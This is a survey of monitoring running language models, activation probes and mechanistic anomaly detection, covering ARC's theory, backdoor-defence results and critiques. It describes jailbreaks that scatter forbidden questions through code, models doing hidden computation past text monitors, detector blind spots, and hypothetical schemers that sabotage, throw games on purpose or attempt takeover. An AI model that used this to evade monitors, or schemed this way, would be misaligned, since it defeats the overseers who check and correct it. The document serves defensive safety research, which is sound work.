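# Monitoring and Intervening in Language Models as They Run, and the State of Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

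## How a running model can be watched, and what counts as an anomaly

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training, which happens beforehand. At each step the model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, and its operator can read them as it runs.

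A monitor scores a running model's inputs, activations or outputs and can raise an alarm. An intervention is an action the operator's software takes in response or as a precaution, such as stopping the reply, passing the case to a slower check or a person, or changing the activations to alter the rest of the computation. Monitors usually look for something their builders could describe in advance, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a more ambitious proposal for detectors that start from examples of normal behaviour and would flag any output the model produced by a different internal mechanism, even if nobody had thought of that kind of misbehaviour.

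### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user pastes in an email and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer reads a token's vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Halfway up the stack, the vector is therefore a running sum:

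x_ℓ = x_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_ℓ

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector and each Δ is what one layer added. This running sum is the residual stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a monitor that reads a single middle layer has access to much of what earlier layers computed.

Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last word of the request can reflect something in the first line of the email. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

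*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases in running a model. In the first, "prefill", the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, "decode", it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, taking each new token back in as input, until it produces a special end token.

To avoid repeating work, the system caches two vectors per token and layer, the key and value that attention needs. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) puts the cache at about 40 GiB for a 128,000-token prompt on one 70-billion-parameter design. The cache does not hold the residual stream, so a monitor has to read residual-stream vectors as the model computes them, unless the system stores them separately or runs the text again.

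### Where a monitor can act

The first chance to intervene is after the model has read the prompt and before it answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. A high score for cyberattack content lets the system intervene before generation continues. But a harmful prompt can look innocent at this stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to assemble and answer it.

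A classifier built at Anthropic assesses the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, using the whole conversation as context. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older pair of classifiers that judged the prompt and reply separately. The newer system's rate is about half the older one's, though both counts are small.

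A monitor can also check the whole reply before it is released, but the user then can't read any of it until the check is finished. Services that display text as the model writes it largely lose this option, so Cunningham and colleagues needed a usable score throughout the reply.

An agent is a model that calls tools to send email, edit files or run code. Some of these actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it helps to check the agent before the tool runs. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) takes readings after the agent has read untrusted content, before it selects a tool, and before the tool runs. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reads the residual stream after the agent finishes reasoning and before it starts its tool call. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes using one probe to estimate whether the task needs a tool and another to estimate how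 risky the next call is. A rule then combines the two estimates to allow, review, sandbox or block the call.

A check at this point can also work without using activations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such a check in everyday use. The company's programming agent sends each tool call through a classifier that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

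### What activations might add, and what reading them costs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor that reads the text a lot of information. The case for monitoring a model's internals depends on computation that the text doesn't reveal.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 frontier models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. They inserted meaningless filler before the answer, such as a fixed list of animal names. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, yet accuracy rose by as much as 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint while doing its main task just as well. These were toy problems in multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables, and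 the experiment did not test whether a model could hide real misbehaviour this way.

Activations may also provide information earlier than the text does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations are a better guide than its written tokens to which steps in a chain of reasoning are important, and that this is true before the model has written the steps that follow. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that models commit to a decision internally before it appears in the text, and extends it to decisions about using tools.

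A model can also represent things it doesn't write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into sentences. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the translations showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude recognised it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The translations can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for corroboration before trusting them.

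Monitoring a model's activations may not work better than monitoring its text for a given task. In experiments by Fayyazi and colleagues, once an agent had written out its plan, a monitor reading that plan predicted unauthorised actions as well as the internal readout did, or slightly better. The readout did better at a different task, predicting false reports, when agents were told to keep permissions out of their visible reasoning. This advantage is narrower than the general argument suggests, but it occurs in a situation where an overseer would most want it.

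A stronger argument is that monitoring activations takes little extra compute, because the model has to calculate them anyway. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while the model itself performs billions. Kramár and colleagues used probes to match or beat classifiers built from full language models, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

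Activation readings that take little compute also make good first filters. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends probes as the first layer in a hierarchy of monitors, followed by checks that take more compute. When Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of cases their probe was undecided about to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's translator, by contrast, writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, which is far too many for routine monitoring of long transcripts.

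### Four tasks that people confuse

Writers use "detection" for at least four different jobs:

- Recognising a known kind of misuse. The builders collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Example: a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and the classifier has learned from many such requests.
- Spotting an unusual input. The detector compares what comes in with what usually comes in. Example: a bank's customer-service assistant receives a page of medieval Latin.
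- Finding a backdoor in a model at rest. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Example: in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, entrants received a model and had to work out whether it contained a backdoor, without ever seeing one go off.
- Recognising that this output came from an unusual mechanism. Example: a model predicts that security cameras will go on showing a diamond in its vault. Normally it predicts this because the diamond will still be there; this time, because a thief will have swapped in a fake.

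The diamond example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed MAD. Researchers use "mechanism" roughly in the sense described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), where a network's learned parameters implement algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output. Different series of steps can produce the same words, so checking the answer doesn't show which one ran. The possibility that a correct output has an abnormal origin also motivates *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

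ARC notes that a model might handle an ordinary input through an anomalous mechanism, or a strange input in the normal way. For example, a message in medieval Latin may get the same polite request to rephrase as any other unclear message.

The difference matters for agents that read text written by strangers, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email. Sinha distinguishes exposure, where the agent's input contains such instructions, from commitment, where the agent goes on to obey them. On the main set of tests, monitors trained in the usual way, to separate unsafe cases from all others, mostly learned to detect exposure, so they flagged attacked agents whether or not the attack worked.

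Backdoors can also cause confusion, because they come up in two of the four jobs. Inspecting a model at rest for a backdoor means searching for a trigger that could be almost anything. ARC expects monitoring a running model to be "radically easier", since the monitor already has the triggering input and only has to detect that something is abnormal. Researchers therefore often test MAD methods on backdoors without requiring them to find the trigger. The methods also shouldn't depend on a trigger existing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) explains that anomaly detection avoids assumptions about how the abnormal behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detection typically assumes rare codewords or patterns.

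Unlike methods that recognize known misuse, MAD works without labelled anomalies. Erik points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that with such labels the problem would become ordinary supervised learning. Without them, a detector has no built-in way to tell sabotage from a harmless new mechanism, such as the one a model might use to solve a new kind of puzzle honestly. The field also has no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, though ARC is trying to formalize the idea of a "usual reason".

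### Trusted sets, scores and error rates

A MAD detector learns from a trusted set instead of labelled anomalies. The trusted set consists of examples on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and for normal reasons. If the set contains misbehaviour, the detector will learn to treat it as normal. The detector uses these examples to compute an anomaly score, which measures how far a new case departs from them. A simple score is the distance between the new case's activations and the average activations on the trusted set.

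A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but lets more bad cases through. Fayyazi and colleagues set their threshold so that 10% of authorised critical actions in their development data would trigger an alarm. On new data, it caught 84–98% of violations and wrongly flagged 7–14% of authorised critical actions. The finished system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That percentage is a share of everything users sent, whereas the 7–14% is a share of authorised critical actions only.

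When harmful requests are rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

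Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The score depends heavily on which good cases are included. A probe that Sinha trained in the usual way scored 1.000 at distinguishing attacked but safe agents from agents that were never attacked, but 0.629 at distinguishing agents that obeyed the attack from agents that resisted it. When retrained on only attacked cases, the better of two probes scored 0.853 on the second task, and a simple classifier of the visible text trained on the same cases scored 0.855.

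The data a detector can learn from also depends on whether it runs online or offline. An online detector judges each case as it arrives and can learn only from the trusted set. An offline detector judges a whole batch together, so it can also learn from the unlabelled cases, for instance by finding that some of them form a separate cluster. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to one where an operator can tolerate some failures and improve the detector over time. Online detection is meant for the harder situation, in which the first failure already does serious damage.

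Different kinds of evidence for these methods support different conclusions. A theoretical argument can show that a method would work if its assumptions held. Experiments with planted anomalies have known answers, but the researchers chose what to plant, and Erik warns that all such benchmarks may represent realistic cases poorly. Tests on labelled data measure how well a detector recognises what people already know to look for. An audit report can establish that a tool found something real in one model, but it gives little indication of how often the tool would miss. Engineering measurements show how much computation and delay a method adds. Deployed systems provide alarm rates on real traffic, but nobody knows how many bad cases they missed.

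## The theory of detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano of ARC set out the case for MAD in a November 2022 post describing joint work with his ARC colleague Mark Xu. The post follows up an earlier ARC report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when everything its operators can observe looks fine. That report had already used the example of the diamond and the vault, in which a model that predicts camera footage may in some sense know that a thief is about to take the diamond, but still predict footage that shows a diamond.

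### The normal reason for a prediction

ARC starts from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these situations, the model predicts millions of pixels that show a diamond consistently from every camera angle and from one moment to the next. Something about the model's weights and inputs must account for such a specific pattern, perhaps that the model tracks light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC calls such an account a mechanistic explanation. For each new prediction of a safe diamond, ARC checks whether the same explanation still applies.

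In the fake diamond example, the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the old explanation, that the arrangement of atoms is stable, fails. ARC argues that it would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was. If a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, ARC thinks it plausible to say that the robber hasn't stolen it.

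In the general version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted set D, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, MAD tries to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain f's variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

A toy example makes the question concrete. Take

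f = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_10 + 10t

where each x is +1 or −1, independently and with equal chances, and t is 0 in every trusted case. The mean of f on the trusted set is 0. Here are two new cases, both with f = 10:

| New case | Sum of the x terms | 10t | f | Trusted cases with as many +1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten x are +1, t = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five x are +1, five are −1, t = 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | about 1 in 4 |

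On the trusted set, f varies because of the x terms. These terms account for all of the deviation when every x is +1, and for none of it when t = 1. The x values are rarer in the all-plus case, so a detector that looked for unusual numbers of +1s would wrongly flag that case instead of the t = 1 case.

A detector that also looked at t would notice the change, since t had never been 1 before. But a real network has so many internal quantities that almost any new input will give some of them values they never took on the trusted set. If another variable, u, were also always 0 on the trusted set but didn't contribute to f, an ordinary outlier detector would treat u = 1 and t = 1 alike. On ARC's definition, only t = 1 would matter, because t contributes to f.

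ARC hopes the same approach would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other goal. Its example is a video-predicting model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The model predicts accurately during training to survive, then gives false predictions once deployed to help a robot rebellion. Its predictions vary during training because its beliefs about the videos vary, but after deployment they vary because of its strategy, and a successful detector would pick up this change. The operators could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC notes that this may be inadequate if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can supervise the case properly even after the detector flags it.

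### Explanations weaker than proofs

In the toy example, the formula shows what each term contributes. A trained network comes with no such formula, and nobody expects to prove that its weights keep a diamond in place. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) turn instead to heuristic arguments, the reasoning mathematicians use to make good guesses about things they can't prove. These arguments rely mainly on the presumption of independence, which is to estimate the mean of XY as the mean of X times the mean of Y unless there is a known relation between X and Y.

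Their leading example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² for both, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Noticing a relation between the two events can change this estimate. For instance, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A relation can also show that an estimate is entirely wrong. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

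Assuming independence can also give wrong answers in very small computations. Christiano, Neyman and Xu work through a logic circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates outputs 1. If every gate's inputs were independent, each of the two earlier gates would output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit would output 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or nearly a half. The correct probability is 2/8, because the two earlier gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

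Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until someone supplies a complete proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and adding an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, which tracks selected correlations through a circuit, often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

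They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the guess is now further off. Someone who picks valid arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

For the toy function f, a heuristic argument is easy to write. Ten independent terms with a variance of 1 each give a total variance of 10, which matches the variation on the trusted set without any contribution from t. For a neural network, one of ARC's methods is cumulant propagation, which starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and estimates the corresponding statistics layer by layer. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC describes how an explanation could be used to detect anomalies.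 The explanation would identify the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, which might include the product of three activations, and the detector would look for outliers only among those features. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the hope that formalizing this reasoning would let researchers define "mechanistic anomalies" mathematically.

Running the model on many inputs and averaging the results would not be a substitute for a mechanistic estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates why with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 600 pluses and 400 minuses, sampling puts the average over all the numbers at 0.2, because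 it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 known scores change only their own contribution, and the estimated average is 200/2^30, or about 0.0000002. ARC wants to avoid ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, because that assumption fails for a deceptive model.

### Allowing for bad cases among the good

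Tampering may have some probability even on a carefully chosen trusted set, in which case a full explanation of the model's behaviour will include tampering as one of its parts. ARC's proposed rule deals with this by assuming the worst. Say that, among trusted cases where the model predicts a safe diamond, a locked door accounts for 90%, a guard for 9.9% and tampering for 0.1%. The operators can't tell which of these reasons is bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than some small share ε, say 0.5%. The rule then works as follows:

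1. Find every combination of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour, here 99.5%. Each of these must include the door and the guard, but can leave out tampering.
2. For a new case, take the combination that explains the least of the model's prediction.
3. If that combination leaves the prediction unexplained, treat the case as suspect.

A diamond that is safe because of the guard passes, since every permitted combination includes the guard. A tampering case fails, because the door and the guard together don't explain it. If the operators were less confident and set ε at 10%, the door alone would be a permitted combination, and the rule would flag diamonds that are safe because of the guard. ARC illustrates this problem with a behaviour that has a billion equally common harmless reasons. With ε set at one in a billion, any single reason might be the bad one. ARC considers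 these false alarms mild and manageable.

The rule also needs limits on how explanations can be divided. Choosing reasons should be like picking terms from a sum, as with f. If a partial explanation could accept or reject individual cases arbitrarily, the test would be useless.

Nobody can yet run this procedure on a language model, because nobody can produce the explanation it starts from. Experimenters use substitutes instead. For example, some measure distances between activations in quirky models, which follow a faulty rule in one context. Others use influence functions, which compare how outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

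### A backdoor game with provable answers

ARC has also studied a simpler problem in which every term has an exact definition. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and a function f from some class F. The function answers 0 or 1 to every input.
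2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, also from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal chances, and has to tell which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw further examples of its answers. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender has a chance of winning because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Otherwise the attacker could make the original and backdoored functions symmetric, and no defender could tell them apart.

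With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class F. This is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function matching every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore approach certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, or in formal notation ε = o(1/d).

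The defender can win by relearning the function many times, each time using a fresh sample of the given function's answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The samples are small enough that most contain no input on which f and f\* disagree, so most predictions reflect the original f. If a majority of the predictions differ from the given function's answer, the defender flags the input. For d = 100 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the proof uses about 200,000 examples per prediction and limits the defender's error to roughly 0.15%. Conversely, if F can fit any pattern of answers on d inputs, the attacker can flip the answer on one of them without leaving any evidence in the answers on the others.

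This general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also study defences that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. But no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a very broad class, if one-way functions exist and programs can be efficiently obfuscated. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the program so that no efficient algorithm can find the change. The defender then does at most negligibly better than a coin flip.

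Decision trees are a case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree doesn't have too many leaves, the defender can just count the bits the tree read for this input and raise the alarm if the count is unusually high. Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after *a* bits in *f* and *b* bits in *f*\*. Every input with the same values for those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree on at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. A backdoor that changes only one input in a million must therefore have *a* + *b* of at least 20, so at least one of the two paths must read ten or more bits. Random inputs seldom follow such a long path in a small tree, so a long path suggests the backdoored tree. This check takes no more time than running the tree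 once.

This is the nearest thing in the theory to a working mechanistic detector, since it examines how the function reached its answer. It is unclear how much carries over to language models. The proof for decision trees relies on their simple structure, and the whole game relies on a random trigger, while a scheming model could choose when to misbehave. The impossibility result is a worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training obfuscates anything, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still takes it seriously. According to its overview, obfuscation could make it hopeless to analyse finished weights, so ARC wants to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

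In a comment under ARC's post, Christiano also asked more generally whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two clearly different mechanisms produced a computation's output, when either could have. He knew of no counterexample. One of his test cases is an old check for prime numbers, which tests whether x^n and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. They always do when n is prime, but they also do, by a kind of coincidence, for a few composite numbers such as 561. A small change to the check separates these composites from the primes. Christiano couldn't say whether this was luck or an instance of a general rule, and ARC took the question further in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. Even if an efficient test always exists, it can be very hard to find when the program is obfuscated.

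### Harmless novelty

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC and came away pessimistic, gives the most detailed criticism of the theory in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). One of his objections is that sabotage is hard to distinguish from a harmless new mechanism. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. If the trusted set contained no nanobots, it is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would classify this case as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. He expects false alarms even when a robber uses an unfamiliar drill, whereas his former colleagues expected them only from more outlandish events. He doubts that this disagreement means much while nobody has an actual algorithm.

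ARC described a version of this problem in 2022. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted case, then a clever defence against a real thief is a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. In the toy example, t = 1 could stand for either the defence or the tampering. ARC responded that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do a great deal, and that for catching deceptive models it may be enough to flag every strange case and have someone examine it. That works only if strange cases are rare enough to examine, and Matolcsi doubts that they are.

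ARC's main hope was to be more precise about which step in a chain of causes has to be normal. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, pointed out that a new cancer drug can't cure patients "for the normal reason", because no earlier cure exists for comparison. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for an unusual one.

To locate the right link, ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes, or if the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both, the readings no longer have that common cause. The detector would look for a partial explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement on the trusted set and for each reading in the new case. Among such explanations, it would look for one that explains as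 little as possible of the agreement in the new case. If the AI protected the diamond in a clever way, any such explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, so it also explains the agreement. If a thief tampered with the sensors, the explanation can account for each reading separately and leave the agreement unexplained, which raises the alarm. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better notion of explanation, and Christiano said he was more confident in the research direction than in this strategy.

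### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi worked at ARC, a related idea had become its plan for unfamiliar situations. A detector could ask the model what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its proposed actions, and look for contradictions. Partial tampering tends to produce them. If the AI carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows a bare shelf. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions may leave the vault unlocked and empty, but all the cameras will show it empty.

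Matolcsi calls this clever and supports experiments along these lines. He sees four gaps in it as a solution:

- Nobody has worked out how to do it in a principled way, or why heuristic arguments would be the right tool.
- The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them. Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could get around this.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Carrying out half of the hiring would probably lead to complete tampering or none.
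- An honest AI might have to protect the cameras from a robber who is tampering with them. Delete half of its actions and the robber gets to half of the cameras, so the test flags the honest AI.

Matolcsi understood ARC's answer to the problem of hired help to be that the detector would delete parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. One part might be "the hired people will tamper with one camera", and without it the predicted picture would no longer be coherent. But an explanation of honest guarding also contains facts like "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi doesn't know what the cameras should show if that fact is deleted. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal. ARC accepted the honest camera guard as a weak spot and had no solution as of 2025. The test could therefore miss tampering that an AI delegates and raise an alarm at honest guarding, and neither situation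 seems far-fetched for a capable AI.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi also doubts that MAD would catch a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well only as a means to gaining power. Such a model always does whatever best serves its long-term power, which means being helpful during training and one day betraying its users. On a broad reading of "reason", the betrayal happens for the same reason as everything else the model has done. A narrow reading would make the betrayal an anomaly, along with many harmless things. The schemer may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case betrayal isn't entirely new.

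Christiano had answered a similar objection in 2022, when Vikrant Varma raised it in the comments under ARC's post. Suppose that on each input the model decides whether to tell the truth or act against its users, and that it always chooses the truth on the trusted set. Replacing the result of that decision with the constant "tell the truth" wouldn't change the model's behaviour on the trusted set, so an explanation of that behaviour can use the constant. That explanation doesn't cover a later lie, so the worst-case rule flags the lie.

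This is a good reply if the deliberation is a separate part of the explanation. But it amounts to choosing the narrow reading, which can also flag harmless novelty. If no trusted case involved nanobots, an explanation can treat "no nanobots" as a constant, and then it fails to explain the heroic defence. The reply therefore still needs something like the two-sensor idea to limit false alarms. It also requires past sabotage to account for less than ε of the trusted behaviour. Above that level, every permitted explanation might have to include the sabotage, and the rule could stop flagging it.

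Ramana Kumar, another commenter, objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. He argued that if "the model knows the diamond is gone" means only that the usual explanation no longer applies, no counterexample is possible. Christiano disagreed, saying that people could look for a model that plans elaborate sensor tampering in a way that no heuristic argument could distinguish from its normal behaviour. Once the method existed, they could also test it on backdoors and real cases of tampering. He accepted that it is hard to judge the last step of a plan before anyone has completed the first.

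### Comparing a fast model with a slow trusted one

Because it is hard to define an anomaly, ARC often works on a special case called safe distillation, where the definition is clear. It involves a slow, trusted model T and a fast model U that has learned to give the same answers but might be a schemer. An anomaly is any case in which U acts differently from how T would. The detector has to run about as fast as U, so it can't run T and compare. Such a detector might be possible in principle, since U must contain the information it needs to match T's answers. According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks it would definitely have to solve safe distillation in order to solve MAD.

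The rough plan was to find parts of U that do the same job as parts of T. Matolcsi doubts that this is feasible, and gives chess as a case where it looks hopeless. Suppose T searches every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time, and U is a strong chess-playing network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search. He expects similar trouble with language models if U answers immediately while T reasons at length. If the models can also search the web or consult people, the reasons they agree depend partly on what is on the web, and not only on the models' weights.

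Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC* and the discussion below it, describes a way to detect when a chess-playing network is going to lose on purpose, without comparing two models. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to estimate its chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. This estimate would be lower in a game the network was going to throw, though the explanation would never include a statement like "the model isn't trying". For a language model, the operators could estimate how likely it is that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong. That estimate should jump when the model begins an attempt to take over.

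Christiano concedes that this approach fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would notice. Fixing this by also asking what caused the evidence brings back the original problem of the diamond and the cameras. Estimating the chance of a bad finding avoids having to match U with T step by step. But it still requires an explanation of the network, which nobody has for a strong chess program, let alone a language model.

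### ARC's plans in 2026

The current plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not depend on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). ARC's researchers want to record structure in a model as it forms during training, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The ARC overview lists MAD as the last of five ingredients and marks it optional. The hope behind MAD sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The overview's author can't say how MAD would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either. Many colleagues still think it possible, and if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its task. For now, ARC has mostly set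 it aside. An undated research page, *MAD Agenda*, aims to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

Most of the recent work is on estimation. ARC's matching sampling principle is that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. Trained networks are harder because they contain learned structure, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

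Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He still believes that explanations would help developers train models according to the causes of what they observe, but ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he thinks the fundamental bottleneck will probably be finding explanations. He considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. ARC can't yet find good explanations for even the simplest networks, and Christiano says that explaining the tiny models in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone.

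Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. They don't include a working anomaly detector, so the 10% is not a forecast for MAD. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's technical approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

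## Experiments that compare activations with a trusted set

Some experiments compare activations instead of using the explanations in ARC's theory. Experimenters record a model's activations on trusted cases, then check whether its activations on a new case look similar. They assume that an unusual mechanism produces unusual activations. Erik describes this kind of work as a complement to ARC's that doesn't need a principled definition of "reasons". Researchers have mostly tested this approach on models with a fault they planted themselves.

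### Distance from normal

The simplest detector works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted set and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last token of each prompt.
2. Compute the average of these vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together.
3. For a new case with activations x, compute the Mahalanobis distance, and raise an alarm if it is too large:

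d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

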